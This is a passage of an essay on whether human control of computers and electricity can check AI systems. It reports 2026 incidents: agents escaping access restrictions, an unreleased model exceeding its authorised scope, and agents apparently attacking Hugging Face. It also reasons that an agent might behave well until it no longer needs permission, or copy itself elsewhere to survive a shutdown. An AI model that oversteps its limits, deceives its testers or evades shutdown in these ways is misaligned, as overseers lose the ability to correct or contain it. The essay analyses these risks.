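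The essay's example of successful foresight also shows how long construction can take. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, and the first rocket got there 41 years later. A faster mind could have done the calculation in seconds, but someone would still have had to build the engines.

### Who can cut the power

The people who supply an AI system's electricity can also withhold it, and in 2026 they sometimes did. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its latest models' training. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed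 within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Those decisions support Grace's argument that people would have reason to avoid using an AI whose behaviour they couldn't predict, even if it did the work well. By misbehaving, GPT-6.1 Astra lost access to customers, computers and electricity that a more obedient model would have had. An agent that planned further ahead might conclude that it should behave well until it no longer needs permission, so this evidence is less reassuring about systems that can tell when people are testing them.

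A pause also requires someone to notice the problem. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th. On the 20th, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents were running on ordinary company hardware, and OpenAI could contain them once it knew. If they had copied themselves to computers elsewhere, switching off the original machines would not have been enough to contain them.

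No public report describes an AI system securing its own energy supply, or keeping hardware running for long against its owners' wishes. Every system in these cases ran on computers people had bought and electricity people were paying for. This may be partly because the agents didn't try to get their own, since most were working on an assigned task and had all the electricity they needed for it.
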